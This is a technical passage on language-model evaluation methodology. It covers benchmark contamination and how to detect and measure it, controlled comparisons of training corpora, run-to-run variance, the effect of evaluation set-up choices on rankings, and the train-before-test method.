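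Some of the 19-point advantage may reflect better general language ability. But starting from Ettin improved the 1-billion-parameter model by only about 1 to 2 points on three other tasks, much less than on WinoGrande. A 136-million-parameter model that also started from Ettin scored 51.0%, so the exposure didn't help at every size.

All of these models had the same fine-tuning on Icelandic WinoGrande, and the advantage remained afterward. Most of the encoders without Ettin's weights stayed near chance even after fine-tuning, so there was probably too little of it to teach the task, and the saturation assumption fails in that case. None of the Icelandic test sentences appeared in Einarsson's training corpus, and removing overlapping text from it could not have removed what the model had already learned in English.

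## Test questions in the training data

Developers try to prevent contamination by filtering test questions and their answers out of the training data, but the filters miss many reworded versions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining text for reworded test questions. They found at least one reworded version of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming contests. When they applied filters that several developers had described, the best one removed 6.5% of the reworded CodeForces problems, and none removed more than 0.3% of the reworded MBPP problems.

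Finding test questions in a model's training data does not tell us how much they raised its score. In experiments, the effect ranges from nothing to more than 50 points, depending mainly on how often a question was repeated in training and how much other text the model was trained on afterwards.

### What can leak

In the mildest case, the training data contains a test question without its answer. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tested this on 25 text classification tasks. Dubey gave BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, extra pretraining on unlabelled texts, either from the test set or from other texts of the same kind, and then fine-tuned the models on 50 or 100 labelled examples. The extra pretraining raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Using test texts instead of other texts changed the average by only −0.4 to +0.5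 points, with no consistent direction. A zero-shot version with Mistral 7B also found no advantage from using test texts.

This result does not apply to every benchmark. The source of a HellaSwag question contains the correct ending, whereas a film review doesn't contain its own label. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) makes this point about PIQA, a similar test of everyday physical knowledge. For 93 of PIQA's 1,838 questions, both the question and the solution overlapped with the pretraining text.

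If the training data contains a test question and its answer, the model can memorise the answer. The data can also contain a paraphrase of the question, a translation or a different problem with the same solution, which a search for identical wording will miss.

Leaks during fine-tuning can be especially damaging because the dataset is small. In an experiment from *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. It averaged 53.3% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks. That increase is more than half of the improvement that 1.2 million clean examples gave.

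Such leaks also happen by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic logic puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for correct answers. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. Test questions can also leak through synthetic data, since a language model that writes practice questions may reproduce test questions from its own training.

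### Searching the training text

Anyone can search an open corpus for test questions. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* does this for a list of benchmarks and publishes the share of questions it finds in each corpus. With a closed corpus, outsiders depend on the developer's report. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 32 models. Four, including GPT-NeoX and OLMo, had open training data, and the developers of another five had published overlap figures. The other 23 had neither open training data nor adequate published figures. We therefore know more about test questions in OLMo's training data than in most other models' data, but this doesn't mean that OLMo's data contains more of them.

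The standard search looks for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Brown and colleagues used runs of 13 words for GPT-3:

1. Cut each test question into all its overlapping runs of 13 words.
2. Look for these runs in the training text.
3. Mark every question that has a match.
4. Score the model again on the unmarked questions and compare this score with the full one.

OpenAI meant to remove text that matched test questions before training GPT-3, but a bug left some of it in. Retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI could only estimate the effect on the model's scores afterwards.

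Word matching produces false alarms when a question quotes a well-known passage, because the passage may be in the training text without the question or its answer. It also misses reworded questions. For example, changing the 10th and 20th words of a 30-word question leaves no run of 13 words to match.

Comparing marked and unmarked questions can mislead, because the unmarked ones may be easier or harder. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) notes that such comparisons usually found small differences, in either direction. But Meta estimated that overlap might have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag.

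*HRM-Text* (2026) follows Meta in grouping questions by how much of their text overlaps with the training data. Questions with under 20% overlap count as clean, and those with 80% or more count as dirty. It then tests whether a group's accuracy differs from that of a random group of the same size by more than chance would explain. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) proposes judging each overlap measure by whether models do better on the questions it marks as contaminated.

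To catch rewording, a developer can turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for texts with similar embeddings. *IronLLM* (2026) uses this method for fine-tuning data and looks for shared 5-word runs in pretraining text. Texts with similar embeddings may only share a topic, so Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model judge whether the closest pairs were duplicates. They checked its judgments against their own labels and found that it wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. But it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem covered only part of the test problem or the reverse.

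Their definition of a duplicate includes any training example from which a model could learn to solve the test problem. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and many ordinary programs contain such a function. The 100% figure for MBPP therefore partly reflects how common its exercises are.

### The harness's own tool

The harness has a decontamination tool based on GPT-3's method. The user supplies a file of 13-word sequences from the training corpus, and the harness searches the test questions for them and reports a second score that leaves out questions with a match. EleutherAI's documentation explains how to prepare the file from the Pile. The tool is off by default, and a task must specify which part of each question to check.

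The tool needs the training text, so it can't check a closed model, and it has the same false alarms and misses as GPT-3's method. It also changes only the reported score, after the model has already learned from the text. The tool in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* works before training. It collects sequences of words from the test questions and searches the corpus for them.

### Tests that use only the model

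A tester without access to the training corpus has to look for signs of memorization in the model's outputs. Singh (2026) reviews several methods in *LeakScale*. One of them, Min-K% Prob, averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising tokens, so a high average suggests that the model has seen the text before. Predictable text can also have a high average, which leads to false alarms.

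Another test uses the order of the questions. A model trained on a benchmark file may assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. If the model was not trained on the file and the published order is arbitrary, that order has a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99 random shuffles, so the tester knows the false-alarm rate in advance. But the test misses questions that appeared in the training data one at a time or in a different order.

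A third approach gives the model the start of a question and checks whether it continues word for word. An exact match doesn't prove that the text was in the training data in that form. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model that completed 74.4% of a set of texts exactly without ever having seen them in that form. A model that doesn't complete a question may still have learned its answer. Singh adds that fine-tuning after pretraining can hide the signs that these tests look for.

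### Training on the test on purpose

The cleanest way to measure the effect is to add test questions to the training data deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text and up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test set, and at around 100 copies they jumped. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model scored close to zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

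Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 made the models much worse at reproducing memorised solutions. Scores fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated models and about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. These models were too small to solve competition problems, so a larger model that can already solve some might respond differently.

The experiment also showed that the harness was marking about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. EleutherAI has corrected the fault, but harness scores for that version of the task from before 23 August 2025 may be too low.

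Multiple-choice scores change with far fewer copies. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, into the training text. They held out 10,000 other questions for comparison and scored both sets zero-shot by log-likelihood. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

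| Parameters | Questions not seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by 15. When all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, the gains ranged more widely, from 5 points to 20.

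More training on new text reduces the effect. Twelve copies made no measurable difference for a 124-million-parameter model that trained on 15 times as much text as in the table. In another experiment, four copies of four benchmarks raised the average accuracy of a partly trained OLMo-7B by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. But when a small model kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, some of the effect remained.

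Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion training tokens. Four copies of each test question now added about 1 point to the score, and 144 copies added 19. Most recent models train on much more text per parameter than the models in the table, so a few copies early in pretraining probably have little effect on their scores. Copies in midtraining or fine-tuning are more worrying, because less new text follows them.

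Two of the 2026 experiments found gains that remained after the questions were reworded. Singh built 2,048 programming tasks, each with four options and a correct answer chosen arbitrarily so that nobody could work it out. For each task, one copy of a model learned the answer during fine-tuning and another did not. Learning the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and the gain remained when Singh reworded the task. This is less surprising given that the model only had to recall a link between a code and a value, which rewording did not change.

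Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both that half and the half the model had not seen in reworded form. The gain on the unseen half looks more like the effect of practising the task on very similar material, since memorised answers can't explain it.

They then mixed 500 reworded MuSR questions into 10,000 fine-tuning examples, and three models gained 10 to 11 points on the unseen half. They call this a natural rate of contamination, but they took the rate from MBPP, whose exercises are far more common, and they had found no reworded MuSR questions in Olmo's data. For Olmo, part of the difference came from the clean model getting worse during fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a few hundred near-copies can raise a score, but it probably overstates the effect on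 a typical MuSR score.

### GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K

Writing new questions of the same kind avoids the need to inspect the training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems intended to match GSM8K. Human solvers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder. A model that does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K has probably adapted to GSM8K in some way.

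They ran both sets in a modified copy of the harness with five examples from GSM8K's training questions. They also ran them with eight examples from elsewhere and a different answer phrase. The table averages their results by family, in percentage points.

| Family | Models | Drop with GSM8K examples | Drop with other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
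| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma | 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The standard error for a single model is up to about 2 points, so many of the individual drops could be due to chance. The consistent drops across Phi and Mistral models are better evidence. Phi-2 still solved 50.4% of the new problems, down from 56.6% on the original ones, so memorised answers explain only a small part of its score.

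Zhang and colleagues doubt that leaked questions explain all of the drop. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. A Mistral model that gave the text a fairly low probability had one of the largest drops, 7.2 points. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data about solution steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their open training data but showed almost no drop. Some developers may also have chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K, which could cause a drop without any leak.

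### How contamination biases a comparison

Contamination would matter less for rankings if it raised every score equally. The increase in a model's score is roughly:

```
increase = share of questions that leaked × average gain on those questions
```

Suppose two equally good models each gain 15 points on leaked questions. If 10% of the test leaked into one model's training data and 40% into the other's, their scores rise by 1.5 and 6 points, and the second model appears 4.5 points better. A leak can therefore strongly affect scores on the leaked questions but barely change the total if few questions leaked.

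The share of leaked test questions varies by model and benchmark. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) collects contamination test results for multilingual benchmarks. On XQuAD, a reading test, it lists the chat version of Llama 2 7B as contaminated and the chat version of Gemma 7B as clean. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it lists both chat models as clean but Llama 3.1 8B as contaminated.

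The gain per leaked question also varies. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained more from the same few copies, so contamination can exaggerate the benefit of size. But larger models don't always gain more. In Singh's tests, Gemma 4 31B gained more than Mistral 7B on database tasks (10.7 points against 3.2) but less on Python tasks (4.3 against 7.2). Singh used a different fine-tuning strength for each combination of model and task, which may explain part of these differences.

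None of these experiments tested the same contaminated models with and without solved examples, so it is unclear whether leaks affect zero-shot or five-shot scores more. A zero-shot prompt looks more like an isolated copy of the question in the training data, which might make the answer easier to reproduce. Solved examples from the same benchmark could also help a model reproduce the answer. The GSM1k results are compatible with this second effect, since scores dropped less for most model families when the examples came from outside the benchmark, but the two prompts also differed in the number of examples and the answer phrase.

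### Does contamination explain much of the progress?

Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that reworded test questions account for part of the improvement on reasoning benchmarks. Training sets have grown much larger, standard filters miss most reworded questions, and developers now produce synthetic exercises on a large scale. Their search probably undercounted the reworded questions because it covered only 1% of the pretraining text.

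There is good evidence that exact copies of test questions explain much less. The strongest models of 2024 did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, and a few copies have little effect after long pretraining. For MMLU, practice with the format explains the lead of newer models better than memorisation does. But this evidence mostly concerns older models and simple tests, and we can infer little from it about near-copies in the later stages of training, where recent developers have added many exercises.

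When a model trains on near-copies of test questions, it is often hard to distinguish contamination from learning. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP exercises, its accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. They warn against reading their results as "debunking" what models can do. After such training, the MBPP score is a poor measure of how the model handles unfamiliar problems, but the model had also become better at writing short Python functions.

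## Comparisons that equalise training data or preparation

Two published models usually differ in training data, size, practice with the test format and exposure to leaked test questions. Researchers can avoid some of these differences by training new models that are alike except for the factor being studied, such as the training text. They can also use train-before-test, which gives existing models the same task-specific fine-tuning before scoring them.

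If two models differ only in their training corpus, the gap between their scores shows which corpus produced the better model. Train-before-test instead compares finished models whose training still differs in many ways, so it can show which model does best after equal preparation, but not which of those differences explains the result.

### One training recipe for every corpus

The developers of a new corpus often train a model on it and compare its scores with those of other groups' models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, point out that the other models usually have a different design, different training settings or more compute. They set up a competition in which participants change only the text:

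1. A participant chooses one of five scales. The smallest is a model with 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens.
2. The participant builds a corpus, either by filtering a supplied pool of web pages or by mixing in text from elsewhere. The full pool contains 240 trillion tokens.
3. The participant trains a model on the corpus with the code and settings fixed for that scale.
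4. A suite of 53 tasks, built on the LLM-Foundry library instead of the harness, scores the model.

One of the main scores, called CORE, averages 22 tasks after rescaling each so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. These are some results for models with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens:

| Training text | CORE |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
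| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Web pages filtered by Li and colleagues' best classifier | 41.0 |

Since the models had the same design, size and number of tokens, the corpora and chance account for the whole 7-point range. In another experiment, at a smaller scale, Li and colleagues changed only the program that extracts text from web pages, and CORE changed by more than 3 points. A comparison of published models would not show this effect.

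The effect of one change can depend on the rest of the corpus. Adding Wikipedia, books, program code and similar sources raised the score of a model trained on C4 by 2.2 points, but lowered the score of a model trained on Li and colleagues' own filtered corpus by 1.2 points. The C4 result therefore does not generalise to every corpus, even though the experiment was properly controlled.

A corpus can also contain practice for the test, which confounds comparisons even when models are trained equally. The best classifier selected pages that resembled instruction data and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The experiment can show that training on these pages produced a better model, but not whether the model learned more facts or got more practice at answering questions. Removing detected MMLU and HellaSwag questions from the corpus did not lower the scores, so leaked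 questions are an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but this doesn't rule out practice.

### Whether small experiments predict larger ones

Training a large model on every candidate corpus takes too much compute, so developers train small ones and assume that the best corpus for them will also be the best for a large model. Li and colleagues tested this assumption with ten ways of building a corpus. Scores at the three smaller scales correlated with scores at the 6.9-billion-parameter scale at 0.84, 0.96 and 0.98, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line. A run at the smallest scale takes about 26 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI models, while a run at the 6.9-billion-parameter scale takes 3,700 hours.

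In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on more corpora. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. This gave 1,050 models, but they stopped the runs for the second and third seeds early at every size except the largest. Each full run used 100 training tokens per parameter. The experiments took about 820,000 H100 hours.

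Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 corpora in all 300 possible pairs. They treated the corpus with the higher average score at 1 billion parameters as the true winner of each pair, and counted how often the scores of small models favoured the same corpus. They call this share decision accuracy. Random guessing would give 50%, while models with 150 million parameters, which need about 2% of the compute of the largest models, reached about 80%.

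Decision accuracy is closely related to Kendall's tau, a common measure of how well two rankings agree:

```
tau = (pairs in the same order - pairs in opposite order) / all pairs
```

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If 80% of pairs are in the same order and 20% are reversed, tau is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6.

The compute needed for a useful prediction depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Easy, models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute gave useful predictions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were poor until the runs were almost as large as the target. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extending it to 1 billion parameters. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one small size.

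Changing the metric helped more. When they ranked small models by the probability of the correct answer instead of by accuracy, they could predict over 80% of the winners on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests with 0.01% of the target compute. The probability can show gradual progress that accuracy misses. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same models to examine whether other measurements can rank the corpora without any benchmark.

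Small experiments give the wrong ranking for larger models when one corpus overtakes another as models grow. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives an example. A model with 35 million parameters did better when its training repeated a set of Wikipedia-based text 36 times rather than 24, but a model with 80 million parameters did better with 24 repetitions. Magnusson and colleagues also often saw one corpus overtake another, though it was hard to tell real changes in ranking from random variation.

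The 80% figure applies to predicting the cloze accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters, which is still small. It does not measure how often the same small runs would pick the best corpus for a model a hundred times larger, or for one that answers with letters.

### Identical settings can favour one corpus

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object to using the same training settings for every corpus, because the best settings depend on the text. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on each of two corpora, the one from DataComp-LM and a version of it with more of the near-duplicate pages removed. At one common learning rate, the original corpus gave better results, both in loss and on the average of five benchmarks. At a slightly higher learning rate, the version with fewer near-duplicates did better.

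Their explanation starts from an approximation for a single training step:

```
change in loss ≈ -η (v · g) + (η² / 2) (gᵀ H g)
```

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, the direction in which the training text changes the weights most. The vector v is the corresponding direction for the text used to measure the loss, and H describes how the loss curves. The first term measures how closely the two directions align, and the second measures the harm from taking too large a step. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

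Suppose the formula gives a change in loss of −10η + 40η² for corpus P and −8η + 10η² for corpus Q. When η is 0.01, the loss falls by 0.096 with P and 0.079 with Q, so P looks better. When η is 0.1, it falls by 0.6 with P and 0.7 with Q.

A developer who will tune the settings of the final model wants to know which corpus gives the best model after tuning. Tuning the settings separately for each corpus would answer this but requires many more runs. Wang and colleagues instead propose training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. In a test on 23 corpora, the ranking from 125-million-parameter models trained this way had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models of 1 billion parameters.

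That ranking used the loss on text from the Pile. At a very low learning rate, the first term dominates, so a corpus does well if it resembles the text used to measure the loss. A low loss on the Pile is useful evidence, but the corpus that gives the lowest loss may not give the highest MMLU score.

Li and colleagues reported that the benefits of better data were largely independent of the training settings, which seems to contradict this. Both results can hold if large improvements persist when the settings change but small ones may not. A comparison that uses one fixed recipe is probably good enough to show that a strong quality filter beats C4, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between two versions of the same corpus.

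### How much repeated training runs differ

Two training runs with the same data and settings still produce different models, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the documents in a random order. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study this variation sufficiently.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. The table compares the standard deviation of the models' scores, averaged over training, with the usual 95% margin of error due to the limited number of questions. All figures except the number of questions are in percentage points.

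| Benchmark | Questions | Final average score | Standard deviation between runs | 95% margin from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 2.74 |
| MMLU, letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 3.98 |

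When two corpora are compared with one run each, the difference between the runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. On ARC-Challenge, this is 0.80 × 1.41, or about 1.1 points, so a gap of up to about 2.2 points could easily come from the starting weights alone. On HellaSwag, the same calculation gives 0.6 points.

The margin in the last column, like the harness's standard error, reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Both models answer the same questions, so much of that uncertainty cancels out when a researcher compares their scores. But neither column accounts for variation from the order of the training data. Magnusson and colleagues changed both the order and the starting weights, and found standard deviations as high as 2 points for some corpora on most tasks.

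Other repeated runs give similar or smaller figures. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.55 points over five runs on six benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compares ten runs at each of five small model sizes. Training mostly followed the same course, but a few runs were clear outliers, and a researcher with only one run might not recognise it as an outlier.

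Variation between training runs can make some conclusions from an experiment less reliable than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model benefits from training on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Over three seeds, the average benchmark score rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either that the artificial sequences helped or that they hurt.

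Large training runs are often too expensive to repeat. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a cheaper way to estimate how much scores would vary between repeated runs. The team trained 20 extra models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. When a benchmark's scores varied a lot between these runs, they also fluctuated a lot between the last saved versions of a single run. A developer can measure this fluctuation without additional training. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the scores of the last 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model covered a range of 1.7 points.

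Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between different models by this fluctuation to get a signal-to-noise ratio for each benchmark. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks, while the spread or the fluctuation alone explained little. HellaSwag scores hardly fluctuate, but at small sizes the models' scores are so close together that the ranking can easily change.

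A controlled experiment can also be too small to detect a real effect. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) used the same approach to test a model design with added layers that mix information between neighbouring tokens. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the variation between seeds hid any benefit. With 1 to 2 trillion tokens, the layers added 0.8 to 1.5 points to an average of 13 harness benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters, one run cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu trained each design at its two best learning rates instead of repeating seeds. The worst run with the new layers beat the best run without them in all four combinations of size and training length.

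### The Oslo study of evaluation set-ups

After training the models, the researcher still has to choose how to test them. In October 2026, Qian and colleagues at the University of Oslo reported a study of 26 models with 2 billion parameters, all with the same design and training settings. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text, and models for the same language differed only in their corpus. For each language, four corpora came from web pages in that language and up to three from machine translation of English text.

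Their most striking example is the near-reversal among the six Norwegian models mentioned earlier. Both set-ups gave the models five solved examples and used the highest score from several prompts for each task.

| Choice | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Letter |
| Metric | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer |
| Adjustment for answer length | None | Divide by characters |
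| Rescaling of each task | Guessing counts as 0 | Measured against the average and spread of all models' scores |
| Average | Over groups of similar tasks | Over all tasks |

At the end of training, Kendall's tau between the rankings from set-ups A and B was −0.6. Of the 15 possible pairs of the six models, 3 were in the same order in both rankings and 12 were reversed. The web corpus MADLAD-400 came first in set-up A and last in set-up B, while two machine-translated corpora moved from the bottom to the top. A developer would have collected more Norwegian web pages based on set-up A, but translated more English text based on set-up B.

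The letter format and the probability metric are a risky combination for such small models. If one model gives each of the four letters a probability of 0.24 and another gives each 0.10, both are guessing, but the first scores more than twice as high because it has learned to expect a letter. Set-up B may therefore have ranked the corpora partly by how well models trained on them had learned the format. Adjusting for length makes no difference when every answer is a single letter.

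This pair of set-ups is one example from many possible combinations, 1,488 for the multiple-choice tasks alone. It shows how far two set-ups can disagree, but not how often they do.

To find more reliable set-ups, Qian and colleagues ran 80 tasks in the harness at 11 points during each model's training. They judged every set-up by three measures:

- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score. It is 1 if the score rises at every step.
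- Non-randomness is the gap between the best final score and the score for guessing, divided by the typical fluctuation over the last five saved versions.
- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings at successive points, leaving out the first half of training.

They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one choice. Five examples did better than zero in 70% of these comparisons, averaged over the three measures. The advantage was greatest for monotonicity, at 84%. But for Norwegian tasks with written answers, zero examples did better on non-randomness.

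The next table gives the percentage of comparisons that some other options won. The larger models are OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B, which Qian and colleagues tested at several points during pretraining.

| Option | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 93 | 63 |
| Accuracy | 6 | 37 |
| Cloze format | 76 | 61 |
| Letter format | 20 | 38 |
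| A single prompt for each task | 37 | 35 |

Five examples remained the better choice for the larger models in all four languages. The advantage of the cloze format shrank for these models, and in Norwegian the hybrid format did best. With only three larger models, these changes are only suggestive. But the result for small models agrees with the ten runs of Madaan and colleagues, in which letter scores on MMLU stayed near chance while cloze scores rose steadily.

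According to these findings, neither set-up in the Norwegian example was good, because set-up A used accuracy, the least informative metric for small models, and set-up B used the least informative format, letters.

Qian and colleagues warn that a set-up could do well on all three measures while testing only a narrow skill. Some options also have a built-in advantage on non-randomness. Taking the best score from several prompts raises even a guessing model's score, but non-randomness compares the result with the score for guessing on a single prompt. The probability metric has a similar advantage because its score for guessing is set at 0, though it also won 92% of comparisons on each of the other two measures.

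DataDecide is a stronger kind of test because it checks predictions from small models against what Magnusson and colleagues later observed in larger ones. The Oslo study shows that five-shot scores usually give a steadier signal during training, but not that they are fairer for comparing models with different amounts of practice with the format, such as GPT-NeoX-20B and the FairSeq models.

### Train-before-test

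Most people who compare models can't retrain them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose equalising the last stage of preparation instead. They extend the fine-tuning adjustment from the earlier study of 56 models to many more benchmarks, and ask whether it makes model rankings consistent across them.

They tested 61 base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families, with up to 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine. All but two were likelihood-based.

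For each combination of model and benchmark, they did the following:

1. They tested the model as released, zero-shot, in the harness. This is direct evaluation.
2. They fine-tuned it on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples for five passes, using a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights.
3. They repeated the fine-tuning at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions.
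4. They tested that version on the benchmark's test questions, again zero-shot in the harness.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models and two rankings of the 61 models for each of the 24 benchmarks. Under direct evaluation, the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means about 76% of model pairs were in the same order on both. After fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

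Benchmarks on the same subject did not agree especially well before fine-tuning. The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a tau of 0.55 under direct evaluation and 0.84 after fine-tuning. The average agreement between the open-answer version of Natural Questions and all other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. These increases suggest that the benchmarks had disagreed partly because the models were unequally prepared for them, and not only because they tested different abilities.

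### Perplexity and a single dominant factor

Fine-tuning might make the rankings agree for an uninteresting reason, such as some models being easier to fine-tune. Zhang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, measured in bits per byte on Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific papers. They used only text from 2025, after all the models' release, so none could have been trained on it. They left out some Gemma models because the harness's way of splitting long texts gave unreliable results for them.

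Under direct evaluation, the perplexity rankings agreed only moderately with the benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.48. The average rose to 0.74 when the models were fine-tuned before both kinds of test.

The more informative comparison used perplexity measured before any fine-tuning. For base models, the perplexity rankings agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at a tau of 0.78, so the fine-tuning probably revealed differences that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, tau was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so these models' original perplexity is a poor guide to their later benchmark rankings.

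Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the table of all model scores. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. If models that were stronger on one benchmark were stronger on all the others by a proportional amount, one combination would capture all the variation. Under direct evaluation, the best combination captured 70%. After fine-tuning, it captured 86%, and 93% among Qwen models alone. Models with more pretraining compute generally scored higher on this combination.

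They suggest that some of the apparent specialisms of released models come from exposure to particular kinds of test. This is plausible, but the single factor is less surprising than it sounds, because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a model 200 times larger will usually be better at everything. The wide range of sizes also makes a high tau easier to reach. It can't explain the improvement, because both evaluations used the same models, but agreement among models of similar size may be well below 0.76.

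### What equal preparation cannot settle

Train-before-test reduces differences in task preparation, though it may not remove them all, as the Icelandic WinoGrande results showed. It leaves differences in size, compute, design and pretraining text. If a Gemma model still beats a Pythia model after fine-tuning, that result alone doesn't show that Gemma's corpus is the reason.

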